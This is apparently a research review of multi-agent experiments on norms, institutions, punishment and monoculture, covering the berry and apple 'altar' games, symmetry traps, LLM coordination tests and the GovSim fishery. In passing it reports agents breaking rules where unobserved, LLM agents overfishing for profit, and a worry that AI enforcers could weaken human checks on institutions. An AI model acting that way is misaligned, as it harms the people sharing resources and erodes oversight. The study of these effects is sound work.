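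The model doesn't explain how a group settles on one institution when several are available. It also assumes that everyone already knows the institution's verdicts, whereas the berry agents have to learn them.

### Three versions of the planting game

*Altared Environments* kept the usual 16 agents, half of which preferred red berries and half green. The researchers varied what an agent gained or lost by zapping and whether there was an altar.

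| Condition | Target of a zap | Agent that zaps a red avatar | Agent that zaps any other avatar | Altar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free zapping | −10 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Hidden rule | −10 | −10 | +10 | None |
| Altar | −10 | −10 | +10 | Always red |

An agent gains a net 10 points for a correct zap because it receives a 20-point reward and loses 10 points for punishing. It loses no points for a zap that hits nobody.

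The altar is a three-by-three block of squares in the middle of the map. Each agent in this condition has an extra input, a memory slot that starts empty. When the agent steps on the altar, the slot fills with the altar's image, but the agent gets no explanation of what the image means. The image stays in the slot after the agent walks away.

The agents trained independently with PPO, in batches of 32,000 steps. Their networks had fully connected layers of 64 and 256 units. The paper mentions no recurrent memory like that of the 2020 agents, so the slot may have been the only way for an agent to carry information from one moment to the next.

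With these payoffs, an agent that zaps without looking at colours gains points as long as fewer than half of its targets are red. Early in training, when agents plant all three colours at random and some have turned grey, at least two thirds of the targets should be punishable. At two thirds, a random hit would earn 3.3 points on average. Agents therefore have a reason to start zapping before they can tell which targets are punishable, but zapping at random loses points once most avatars are red.

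### What changed during training

Without a rule, the agents failed to settle on a colour. With either form of the rule, trained agents had turned more than 95% of the field red by the middle of an episode. The paper shows the field at training iterations 50, 100, 200 and 400, and the altar group had a higher monoculture fraction than the hidden-rule group at all four. (An iteration is one round of collecting experience and updating the networks.) The altar group also earned more throughout training than the hidden-rule group, which earned more than the group without a rule.

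The two groups differed more in their avatars than in their fields. By iteration 400, most agents in the altar group had stopped free-riding and planting colours other than red. Under the hidden rule, several agents were still doing one or the other, although the field was almost entirely red.

The altar results are better evidence of faster learning than of a lasting advantage, because with more training the hidden-rule group might have caught up. If batch size is measured in game steps, 400 iterations come to 12.8 million steps, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues followed their agents for 450 million. If each agent's steps are counted separately, 400 iterations are only 400 episodes. In the poisonous-berry game, groups with one taboo eventually caught up with groups that had two.

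Wrong zaps became rarer in both groups. Correct zaps increased in the altar group but faded away under the hidden rule, where agents largely stopped punishing anyone. (Agents also fired a great deal at empty ground, and the researchers counted these shots separately.)

Correct punishments would normally decline as agents learn to obey, as they did in the poisonous-berry game. The researchers explain the increase by noting that agents may stop planting once the field is uniform, which leaves free riders to punish. But the altar group seems to have had fewer offenders than the other group by iteration 400. If its agents still made more correct punishments, they were probably punishing a larger share of the offences they saw.

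It is odd that the hidden-rule agents zapped so little, because they were surrounded by free riders worth 10 points each. The reason may be that random zapping began to lose points once most avatars were red. If an agent hadn't learned to tell colours apart, the learning algorithm would then make all its zaps rarer, including the profitable ones, and the agent would get little further practice at choosing targets. The main question the experiment leaves open is why this didn't happen to the altar group.

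### Did the agents read the altar?

The researchers predicted that the altar group would learn in three phases. Agents would first connect the colour on the altar with the points they gained and lost by zapping, then punish the right targets, and finally plant red to avoid punishment.

The zap counts and the red avatars fit the second and third phases, although the paper doesn't show that punishment improved before compliance did. The paper gives no direct evidence for the first phase. It doesn't report how often agents visited the altar or compare agents with full slots to agents with empty ones.

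Reading the altar may also not have helped the agents. The approved colour was red in every episode, so an agent could learn "zap anyone who isn't red" from its rewards alone, and the altar would then add no information. A purple triangle in the same place should have worked just as well. In a fully connected network, red pixels in the memory slot have no built-in relation to red pixels elsewhere in the image. The network would have to learn that relation, and doing so would not increase the agent's rewards when the display never changes.

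The slot could instead have helped by recording whether an agent had been to the middle of the map. An agent with no other memory could use this to behave differently before and after the visit, for example by planting first and eating later. Or the altar may have drawn agents together, where they were easier to see and zap. These are guesses, but either would produce the same curves as agents reading the rule.

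The altar group's lead could also be due to chance. The paper doesn't report the number of seeds, and outcomes varied widely from seed to seed in the similar game of Vinitsky and colleagues. The altar group led at four points in training, but these aren't independent results if they all come from the same run.

A simple control would keep the altar and the memory slot but always show a blank grey patch. If that group did as well as the group with the red altar, the gain would come from the extra input or the visits to the altar, not from the displayed rule.

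A better test would change the approved colour from episode to episode. One group's altar would display the current colour, and another's would display a random one. Both groups would have the same memory slot and could learn the rule by zapping and seeing what happened, but only the first could learn it by looking at the altar. If that group punished the right agents from its first visit to the altar onwards, this would be hard to explain unless its agents were reading the colour.

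### Who pays for the punishment

The income curves count the berries that agents ate and the points that targets lost, but not what punishers gained or lost. There is a case for leaving out the 20-point reward for punishing, since it comes from the designers and not from the field, but the curves also leave out the 10 points that punishers lose. The effect of each zap on the group's income depends on which of these gains and losses are counted.

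| What counts as income | One correct zap | One wrong zap |
|---|---|---|
| Berries and targets' losses, as plotted | −10 | −10 |
| Every point that agents gain or lose | 0 | −20 |
| The same, without the 20-point payment | −20 | −20 |

The altar group made more correct zaps, so its lead would probably grow under the second method and shrink under the third. The third is closest to the theory, in which punishers lose something by punishing. The researchers hypothesized that an altar makes coordination faster and reduces the losses involved. The curves support the claim about speed, at least for these runs, but they can't settle the claim about losses because they leave out half the loss from each punishment.

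The rewards for correct zaps are also large. Eight would bring an agent 80 points, slightly more than the 76 that an agent preferring green could expect from an equal share of an all-red field in the standard game. The 2024 ripening rule is different, so this comparison is only a guide to the scale. An agent could score well by zapping offenders without relying much on the harvest. Two offenders that zapped each other once would each gain as many points as they lost, so the rewards could in principle sustain punishment without making any agent follow the rule.

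More importantly, rewarding correct zaps removes the problem that classification institutions are supposed to solve. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer gains from boycotting only if the other buyer does the same, and the institution helps them boycott on the same occasions. In the berry game, a correct zap earns 10 points even if no other agent ever zaps. In *Alignment is social*, a talk on this line of research, Hadfield (2025) argues that an altar's authority comes only from the common knowledge that everyone else will consult it before deciding whom to punish. The berry agents didn't need this knowledge, because the reward function already rewarded zaps that followed the altar's rule.

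So the designers chose the winning colour and rewarded agents for enforcing it. The experiment shows that groups can reach a monoculture under these conditions even when half their members would prefer another colour. It doesn't test whether agents would adopt an institution for their own reasons. The same rewards could presumably establish a worse convention, such as a blue field.

### An altar that changes

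The researchers planned to study altars whose colour changes within or between episodes, and settings with several altars that agree, conflict or can't be trusted. They had a first result for changing altars by December 2024, when the conference tutorial *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* (Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues, 2024) presented an experiment with a version of the apple game.

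Seven agents pick apples, worth 1 point each, from six patches in a red, a blue and a green zone. As in the 2017 game, a patch does not regrow once the agents have picked it bare. The rule allows picking in only one zone at a time. The program chooses this zone at random, with better odds for zones that have more apples, and chooses again when too few apples are left there. If all the zones are badly depleted, nobody may pick, and the altar shows a yellow fire.

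Punishing takes 10 points from the punisher and removes the target for 25 steps. If the target was picking in the wrong place, the punisher gets 20 points. As before, one group could learn the rule only from these rewards, while the other could also visit an altar that displayed the approved zone.

The altar group earned significantly more and depleted the apples less. It made more correct punishments and fewer wrong ones. Its agents also learned to visit the altar regularly, which the berry experiment hadn't shown. This makes sense because visiting the altar gave them information.

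This answers the objection about the constant red altar but raises another, because the altar now also gives information about the apples. An agent that sees only part of the map can use it to find a zone that is likely to be well stocked, and might go there even if nobody punished anyone. Some of the higher income could therefore come from better foraging. Testing a group with the altar but without rewards for punishing would show how much.

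The two games also need different kinds of uniformity. A berry field yields most when it stays one colour, so the altar never has to change. The apple agents do better if they all pick in the same zone for a while and then move on together, because always picking in the red zone would eventually ruin it. A posted rule may be most useful in games like this, where the group has to agree on a choice and later change it.

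*Normative Modules* (2024) provides some evidence from language models about conflicting institutions. In one experiment, several "Chieftains" announce at each step which fruit the group should harvest, and the established members follow only one of them. A newcomer with an added component for learning norms generally followed that Chieftain more often than one without it. In another experiment, the only Chieftain had no authority, and the other agents criticised anyone who obeyed. An agent in such a world has to check whether others act on what the nearest altar displays before following it.

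Hadfield and colleagues also wanted agents to learn "punish what's on the altar" instead of "punish agents who eat blue berries". To test whether the rule transferred, they planned to train agents in the poisonous-berry game and then move them to the apple game. The tutorial reports no results from this test. Agents trained with the red altar would probably fail it, since they had only ever seen the altar show red.

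### Normative competence

Hadfield and two of the other researchers, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, turned these ideas into a research agenda in a 2026 essay about AI agents in democracies for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want to build agents with what they call normative competence. Such agents can detect social punishment, work out which behaviour caused it and adjust what they do next.

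Their formal definition starts with a range of possible communities, each of which classifies actions and punishes violations in its own way. An agent doesn't know which community it has joined and has to find out. It is ε-competent if, across this range, its reward comes within ε of what it would have earned had it known the rules from the start. If an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it, it will lose some reward, so ε can't be zero.

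An agent could do very well by breaking rules where nobody is looking, so the agenda has a second measure, sanction regret. It counts how many more punishable acts an agent commits than the community's normal behaviour would include, whether or not anyone punished them, and gives later acts less weight. A berry agent that ate in a far corner and never planted might have low ε and high sanction regret.

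By this definition, the berry experiment measures hardly any competence, because it includes only one community, where red is the right choice. Agents could score well by memorising that answer. The changing apple altar is closer to what the definition requires, because agents have to keep finding out which zone is allowed.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by a different group, also calls for normatively competent agents. It lists agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning among those that can't recognise existing norms or adapt them. That fairly describes agents that have learned one fixed rule, but it may be too sweeping for the apple agents. Li and colleagues found that further training did little to help language models learn from how others behave.

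The agenda also proposes digital institutions for AI agents to consult. The most ambitious are "Model Specification Institutions", in which citizens' assemblies, juries or expert panels would write standards and judge examples. Agents could train on these judgements or ask for a ruling while working. For example, a retailers' association might set one up so that its members' purchasing agents all resist political pressure when they choose suppliers. A human jury, or a prediction of what it would decide, could settle hard cases.

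### Should agents rely on institutions?

The main argument for this approach is that nobody can write down every rule in advance. Hadfield gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path after training, the robot knocks it over. A person on the same terms would walk around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, because they know what others would think and that breaking it could lose them the job or make them look like a fool. Rules also change, and an agent that consults an active institution can keep up without retraining. *Altared Environments* raises a further argument about legitimacy, questioning what right AI developers have to choose everybody's norms.

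Hadfield goes further and claims that the problem is too hard to solve without such infrastructure, especially when a community has many silly rules. The berry experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because the hidden-rule group also passed 95% red without an altar. However, that group had only one rule to learn, and the rule never changed. A fair test would need dozens of rules, some of which changed during the experiment.

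At the same talk, an audience member worried that institutions could drift away from the people they are meant to serve. Today institutions need human officials and human cooperation, and people can refuse, protest or rebel. If AI agents do the work, this check could weaken, and whoever controls the most agents would gain power. Another questioner asked how the approach would fit social institutions such as marriage and religion. Hadfield agreed that some communities have terrible values, but thought that humans should work this out and that researchers should not settle it by building their own values into AI.

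In reply to the worry about drift, Hadfield said that AI agents can follow institutions without voting, judging or sitting on juries. That addresses who makes the rules but not who enforces them. The Knight First Amendment Institute agenda calls for AI agents to take part in punishment, for instance by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law. It argues that people who deal mostly with AI agents would otherwise have less reason to behave well.

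In Hadfield and Weingast's own model, the buyers have influence over the institution because it needs their help. If AI agents can supply all the punishment that a rule needs, ordinary people may end up like the peasant in the three-buyer example, whose interests the rules don't have to serve. The agenda describes citizens' refusal to obey unlawful decrees as an important protection for democracy, and it calls for agents to distinguish deliberate challenges to a norm from mistakes. But it says little about when an AI agent should refuse to enforce a rule.

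Researchers could study this by changing the incentives in the altar game. Its agents now have no reason to refuse, because they earn 10 points for enforcing whatever colour the designers choose. If the altar showed blue, which no agent prefers, and punishers lost points instead of earning them, an institution would last only if enough agents found it worth supporting. Researchers could then test whether agents stopped supporting a blue altar sooner than a red one.

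## 2026: games in which agents do better by choosing differently

Berry agents harvest more if they all plant whichever colour is on the altar. With many other shared resources, agents do better by choosing differently, because each extra user leaves less for the rest. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) lists charging slots, relay bandwidth and traffic priority among the things that AI agents in phones, cars and drones compete for. If sixteen electric cars all head for the same charger, fifteen have to wait.

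In a congestion game, the standard model of this problem, an agent's reward for using a resource depends on how many agents use it and never rises as that number grows. The simplest case is an anti-coordination game, which rewards agents for choosing differently from one another. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two robots that start midway between two charging bays. Both can recharge at once only if they choose different bays. Two identical robots with the same fixed rule will choose the same one.

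### Two agents and two sites

Suppose agent one chooses site A with probability p and agent two chooses it with probability q. Otherwise they choose site B. If matching pays each agent 1 and differing pays nothing, agent one expects to earn

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The gradient is the change in this payoff per unit of change in p, which is 2q − 1. Agent two's gradient is 2p − 1. A gradient learner raises its probability when the gradient is positive and lowers it when the gradient is negative. If both agents favour A, both probabilities rise to 1, and if both favour B, both fall to 0. From p = 0.6 and q = 0.45, the gradients are −0.1 and 0.2, so agent two's probability changes faster and rises above one half before agent one's falls below it, and both agents end up at A. The agents stay at one half only if both probabilities are exactly one half, and almost any disturbance leads them to the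 same choice.

If the agents instead get a reward of 1 for choosing differently, agent one's expected reward is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to p is 1 − 2q. Two agents that start with the same probability have the same gradient, so their probabilities stay equal. Whether they both start at 0.7 or at 0.3, they move to 0.5 and settle there. They then choose the same site half the time and average 0.5 each, although each would get 1 if they always chose different sites.

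A small difference between the agents changes this. With a step size of 0.01, every update multiplies the gap p − q by 1.02. If the agents start near one half, they divide the sites completely after about 230 updates when the initial gap is 0.01, and after about 700 when it is one millionth. In the matching game, the gap shrinks and any preference the agents share grows.

One half is therefore a saddle point in both games, like a mountain pass that slopes up in one direction and down in another. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that almost every equilibrium with randomised choices is a saddle point in potential games, which include congestion games.

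Some ways of learning do not lead away from the saddle. In the hawk–dove game, two players contest a prize. A hawk takes it from a dove, two doves share it, and two hawks injure each other. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (2021) shows that when the two players come from separate populations, agents that only occasionally revise their choice, based on samples, can settle on an inefficient mix of hawks and doves. Most theory predicts instead that one population will become all hawks and the other all doves.

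This problem isn't limited to software copies. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (2010), Oprea, Henwood and Friedman had people play the hawk-dove game continuously for 120 seconds at a time. When they matched everyone within a single population, where nothing marks one player as the hawk, play came close to the symmetric mix.

### The symmetry trap

In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into a general theorem about AI agents that share parameters, such as several instances of one language model. Gradient learning preserves the symmetry between these agents, which forces them into an outcome the researchers call a "monoculture equilibrium". This outcome is often not Pareto optimal.

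The theorem covers symmetric anti-coordination games. Agents that start identical continue to behave alike, and the set of states in which they do so is called an invariant manifold. They converge to the only symmetric mixed equilibrium, although a difference between them would grow and move them away from it. In the two-site game, the manifold is the line p = q and the equilibrium is p = q = 1/2.

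Karuturi and colleagues measure the loss with a "price of monoculture". The name echoes the price of anarchy, the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the lowest possible cost. In the two-site game, dividing the sites is worth twice as much as the monoculture equilibrium.

They also derive a threshold, δ*, below which differences between the agents' architectures are too small to prevent monoculture. The two-site calculation has no such threshold, because every gap eventually grows. Ending training early would create one. After 500 updates, for example, an initial gap of less than about 0.00005 would not have fully divided the agents. Anything that pulls the agents back together, such as a strong bonus for varied behaviour, could also create a threshold.

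The theorem applies only if the agents make identical updates, which is a strong assumption. If each agent learns from its own experience, one will collide at site A more often than the other, and that difference is enough for their choices to start diverging. Most of the berry agents learned independently, so the theorem would not have applied to them even if they had started with the same weights.

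When one network controls both agents, each has the same probability p of choosing the first site. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above one half. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen tested this in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026), using the XOR game, a two-site game that rewards agents for differing. Ordinary deterministic methods with a shared network succeeded about half the time, however long they trained. The researchers then had each agent draw and broadcast a random number, so that the numbers ranked the agents, and success rose to 100%.

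The random numbers have to differ between agents. Zhang (2026) points out in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* that a random number shared by all agents leaves them as symmetric as before.

Payoffs also affect how much agents gain by choosing differently. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) describes ten robots that each earn 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. They earn nothing for any other combination. Robots with a shared policy do best by all choosing a, which earns them only slightly less than the best combination. This stays a local optimum even if they can change their policies separately.

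Hawk–dove, one of the games in which Karuturi and colleagues tested their theory, shows a different limit. In one version, a hawk gets 2 against a dove, which gets 0; two doves get 1 each, and two hawks lose 1 each. The gradient for playing hawk is again 1 − 2q, so identical learners play hawk half the time and earn 0.5 each on average. If both always played dove, they would earn 1 each, the same average as a hawk and a dove. A single network trained on the pair's total payoff would learn to do this. The identical learners do worse because each learns as if the other's behaviour were fixed, when the other is in fact making the same change.

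Karuturi and colleagues report experiments with policy-gradient learners, language models in repeated hawk–dove games, and firms in Cournot competition, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. They found abrupt changes at the predicted thresholds and lower welfare under monoculture, with p < 10⁻⁸ in every comparison. These p-values make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the losses.

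The experiments with learners are the most direct test of the theorem. Language models don't usually update their weights during a game, and in a repeated game they can use earlier rounds to settle on different moves. For example, after a round in which one happened to play hawk and the other dove, both could repeat their moves. The Cournot result is harder to explain. In the textbook version, where firms have equal, constant unit costs and the price falls linearly with total output, the only equilibrium has all firms producing the same amount, and small gradient steps lead even dissimilar firms to it. A loss from monoculture in Cournot competition would have to come from some other feature, such as fixed costs.

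Random choice leads to more collisions as the number of agents grows. If N agents choose at random among N sites, the chance that a given agent shares its site is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ⁻¹, which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.61 for ten and close to 0.63 for very large groups. *Position* (2026), which argues that teams need to coordinate while they act as well as during training, calculates that the average agent in a large group has a net loss once the penalty for a collision exceeds about 0.58 of the reward for having a site alone. Giving agents fixed identity numbers solves the problem if the best assignment never changes, but the assignment goes out of date if the best one depends on something that no single agent can see.

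### When collisions don't lower the score

Sameness can also be dangerous when it doesn't worsen the agents' results in the game. *The Clone Game* (2026) studies populations of agents that share prompts, objectives, training recipes or software for controlling tools. Its measure, strategic collision, reflects how often agents expose the same action to an attacker. If an attack works against any agent that takes a particular action, strategic collision equals the expected rate at which the attack carries over from one agent to another.

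The usual test of a learning agent is its external regret, the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always taking the best single action. *The Clone Game* shows that agents can have zero regret, be in a Nash equilibrium and earn the maximum while colliding every time. In the matching version of the two-site game, for example, if both agents always choose A, neither could have done better, but one trick that works at A will catch both.

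This requires a game that doesn't penalise collisions. If agents earn more by choosing differently, two agents that always choose A earn nothing, and each would have earned 1 at B, so their regret is at its maximum. But agents that choose each site half the time have no regret on average, because they would have collided just as often at either one, even though they earn half of what they could. Piliouras and colleagues construct algorithms whose regret approaches zero even though they settle on actions that are always worse than some alternative.

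The proposed remedy, Ecological Mirror Descent, builds on a standard method called Hedge, which gives each action a weight and multiplies that weight by a factor that increases with the action's reward. It adds a bonus for actions that are rare in the population and gives each agent a private niche. With the bonus alone, identical agents could all move to the same rare action, so the niche presumably separates them. If the added pressure fades over time, regret stays low, apart from a term that the paper specifies.

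Across six matrix games, the method lowered average collision from 0.569 to 0.430 and the success rate of attacks from 0.613 to 0.472, while keeping 94% of the welfare obtained with Hedge. By a rough calculation, if every agent faces one attack, giving up 6% of welfare is worthwhile when a successful attack reduces an agent's earnings by more than about 43%. The method would be a poor choice where attacks are rare or do little damage.

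### Language models told to match or to differ

Algorithmic monoculture is the similarity between agents that comes from sharing a model, training recipe or prompt. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two parts. Primary monoculture is how similarly agents behave when they have no reason to match or differ. Strategic monoculture is how they adjust that similarity when matching or differing is rewarded.

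The experiment, published in April 2026, used 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. In the picking condition, any valid answer was acceptable. In the coordination condition, subjects earned a reward for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner. In the divergence condition, they earned it for giving a different answer. The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States. Each person saw only one condition and could win a $1 bonus. The researchers also asked each of 16 language models every question 50 times per condition, which produced 28,800 answers. They described the reward to the models but did not pay them.

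The measure is the agreement rate, the chance that two randomly drawn answers are the same. If a model answers "Paris" 40 times and "Tokyo" 10 times, its agreement with itself is 67%. For large samples, the agreement rate is the sum of the squared shares of each answer, the same sum that determines the harvest in the three-colour berry game. A higher value means more food in that game but less reward in the divergence condition.

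| Pair | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The picking column gives the baseline, and the change from it shows the response to incentives. When told to differ, the models cut their agreement by 31 percentage points, compared with 10 for people. Because the models started much higher, this was only about half of their agreement, while people removed about three quarters of theirs. Copies of a model that were trying to differ still agreed more often (27%) than people who weren't trying to (14%).

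Some of the models' change from the baseline may come from extra thought, because the prompts for coordination and divergence told them to think thoroughly and the picking prompt didn't. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with itself less when told to match (79%) than when asked for an answer (89%). Coordination and divergence are better compared with each other, since their prompts differ only in what earns the reward. The 45-point difference between them is strong evidence that the models adjusted to incentives.

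Matching is easy for copies because the same reasoning tends to lead them to the same answer. They also chose answers that stood out as meeting points, such as the number 1, which made up 78.8% of the models' answers when they had to match but only 5.8% in the picking condition. Reasoning alike makes the divergence condition harder. The models' written reasoning there usually recommended an obscure answer, which is sensible, but copies often arrive at the same obscure answer.

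Ballestero and colleagues also checked whether the models lacked alternative answers. When copies of a model were asked to list 100 valid answers and pick one at random, they agreed only 12% of the time, so they could have done much better in the divergence condition. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, increased agreement in all three conditions. The highest temperatures reduced it slightly, but not significantly, and people still did better at differing. People also did better than models that were given the ages, jobs and other traits of real participants. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy made little difference on average, though it helped models that don't reason at length before answering.

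The models varied widely. DeepSeek-R1's agreement fell to 11% in the divergence condition, while Gemma 3 27B's stayed at 92% or 93% in all three conditions. The researchers collected the answers in November 2025, and some newer models are better at choosing differently.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single rounds against copies of themselves. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 matching the symmetric Nash equilibrium. Anti-coordination games were the hardest. Several small open models scored below −0.5, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

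Two agents that draw independently from the same probabilities can't reliably choose different actions, so something must have distinguished the copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. The most likely cue is that the researchers queried one as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. A model could use these numbers to assign the actions, for example by giving the first action to Player 1. The score would then measure how well the model uses labels, and copies without labels could still choose the same action.

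Giving two agents different labels isn't always enough to get them to divide a task. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model divide eight targets without communicating. They also use the phrase "symmetry trap", but for agents whose weights are fixed. If both copies draw from the same probabilities, they can clear all eight targets in the minimum of four steps at most 27% of the time. Naming one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help when the temperature was zero, because the names don't determine which targets each copy should take. The researchers then told each copy to plan how to divide the whole task and take the part that fitted its role. With ten steps allowed, pairs finished 99.3% of these tasks, compared with 40.7% for a standard reasoning prompt.

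### How group size changes the outcome

Most of these experiments involve pairs. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied copies of one model in groups of different sizes. In their naming game, two agents drawn at random each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and the group gets no reward for reaching a single convention.

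The researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word in every possible state of this memory. With two words and five meetings, there are 1,365 states. They stored these probabilities in a table and ran the simulations from it, after checking that the results agreed closely with direct runs of the models. The weights and the table never change, so an agent behaves differently later in a run only because its memory contains different meetings. In the berry experiments, by contrast, conventions formed as training changed the networks from one episode to the next.

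Groups usually settled on one word, and the winning word was more predictable in larger groups. When copies of GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but they tend to cancel out in a large one, so the result there depends on how the model typically responds to its memories.

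This response can strengthen a preference that individual agents already have, create one where they have none, or reverse one. In one reversal, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In a simpler model that Flint and colleagues use for comparison, every agent has a fixed bias, and the initial preference only ever gets stronger.

The group size needed to make the outcome certain ranged from two agents for one word pair with Llama to about 10,000 for another with Qwen. Large Llama groups never settled on one word for two of the eleven pairs. Tests on one agent or a small team can therefore give the wrong idea of what a large deployment will do.

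The researchers call these effects collective misalignment, meaning a difference between what individual agents prefer and what the group does. The groups succeeded by the game's payoffs, because agents that all use the same word always match. The concern is which word they settle on, as it was when the berry agents settled on blue.

### Success or shared failure

Whether a monoculture is a success or a danger depends first on how an option's value changes as more agents choose it. In the berry game the value rises, so Köster and colleagues could treat a uniform field as successful coordination, and such a field can also be stable. At a charging station the value falls, so agents that all make the same choice have failed even if none of them made an obvious mistake.

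Agents can make choices that are too similar even when payoffs reward difference. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) models producers that compete through what they generate. Stronger competition makes their output more diverse, but at equilibrium it is still less diverse than would be best for society, because a producer that copies a popular choice considers its own gain but not the others' losses.

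The argument that similar agents fail together often depends on a payoff that the agents' own game leaves out. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that organisations may use several agents to check one another, although agents built on the same model can agree without having checked anything independently. Suppose three agents each get one answer in ten wrong, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the two extra agents add nothing. Rewarding the agents for agreeing would make this worse, since they could score perfectly while repeating one another's mistakes. The loss from the attacks in *The Clone Game* also comes from outside the game in which the agents learned to match.

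The two views are therefore compatible, but a single group may need its agents to choose alike in one decision and differently in another. Yuan and colleagues tested this by mixing targets that both agents had to choose together with targets that only one could take. Agents that tried to predict each other's moves completed 54% of these tasks, while agents that worked out what each target required completed 99.3%. The berry game has the same mixture, since all sixteen agents benefit from planting the same colour but only one can eat any given berry.

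## 2025 and 2026: language-model agents share resources under hidden and stated rules

The agents in more recent experiments are language models that are already trained when the game begins. During play they usually adapt only through the text in their prompts, such as a record of earlier rounds, messages from other agents and their own notes. A change in their behaviour over twelve rounds is therefore comparable to a change within one episode of the berry game, rather than to the slow shift in planting over millions of training steps.

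Untrained berry agents start by planting at random, but a language model's first move reflects training text about fishing, fairness and shared property. Copies of a model also tend to give the same answer even without a reward for doing so, so a group can look as if it has agreed on something before its members have interacted.

### Agreement without generosity

A group can converge on one strategy, comply with a rule or earn a good income without doing the other two. For example, in *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), twelve agents in groups of four played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each agent received 10 units per round and chose how many to put in a common pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A contributed unit returns only 0.4 to its giver, so a selfish agent gives nothing, although the group does best if everyone gives 10. A group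 has converged equally well whether everyone gives 0 or everyone gives 10.

The researchers privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. When agents could talk before contributing, the standard deviation of their answers about the typical contribution fell from 0.85 in the first three rounds to 0.10 in the last three. Without talk, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.32. Talking raised contributions by about one unit in groups of GPT-4o-mini but lowered them by about as much in groups of Mistral-7B.

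Asking agents about their expectations and showing them their own earlier answers raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units in all four models tested. Measuring expectations this way therefore changes the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

### The GovSim fishery

Many later studies build on GovSim, a set of resource-sharing games that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishery, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. A full lake recovers completely if the agents take 50 tons between them, so each can take 10 tons a month for all 12 months. The instructions explain how the fish multiply but set no quota.

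Of the 15 models tested, GPT-4o did best. It sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs across the fishery and two mathematically equivalent games about grazing and pollution. Most of the other models exhausted the resource within a month or two. These models are now long out of date, so their failure rates are only of historical interest.

GovSim scores survival, total catch, efficiency, equality and how often agents take more than is sustainable. These measure welfare and restraint, and none measures convergence directly, although equality comes close.

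Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment and found that the same models succeeded and failed as in the original. Their results also show that a high equality score can accompany very different outcomes. Groups of GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini agents both scored 100%, but the GPT-4-turbo agents each took 10 tons a month for a year, while the GPT-4o-mini agents each took 20 tons in the first month and emptied the lake.

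This changed when the prompt included a sentence telling agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. GPT-4o-mini agents then also took 10 tons each, every month. Piatti and colleagues call the idea universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gives every agent the same precalculated number, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the principle from that of the number.

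Agents also influenced one another through conversation. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month, before anyone could talk, and cut its catch after the others objected. These groups all lasted the full year. If the lone agent takes 20 tons and the others take 10 each, 40 tons remain and the lake recovers to 80. With three GPT-4o-mini agents out of five, only 20 tons would remain, and those groups collapsed almost at once. But other factors mattered besides the number of careful agents, because one GPT-4o-mini agent among four GPT-4-turbo agents led to collapse within about four months.

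An established group can lose its restraint when a newcomer arrives. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle, then added a fifth that knew nothing of their history and was told to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that survived fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the equality score fell from 94 to 72. In at least one run, though, the residents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

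The story around the game also affected how long the models lasted. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with household rubbish that agents had to clear, and kept the mathematics the same. Nearly every model lasted 12 months, including several that had emptied the lake. Agents sometimes discussed a rota for taking out the rubbish, which they never did for fishing. Berry agents have no customs to draw on, but the researchers suggest that the language models picked up the custom of sharing chores from their training.

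### A lake without a payoff table

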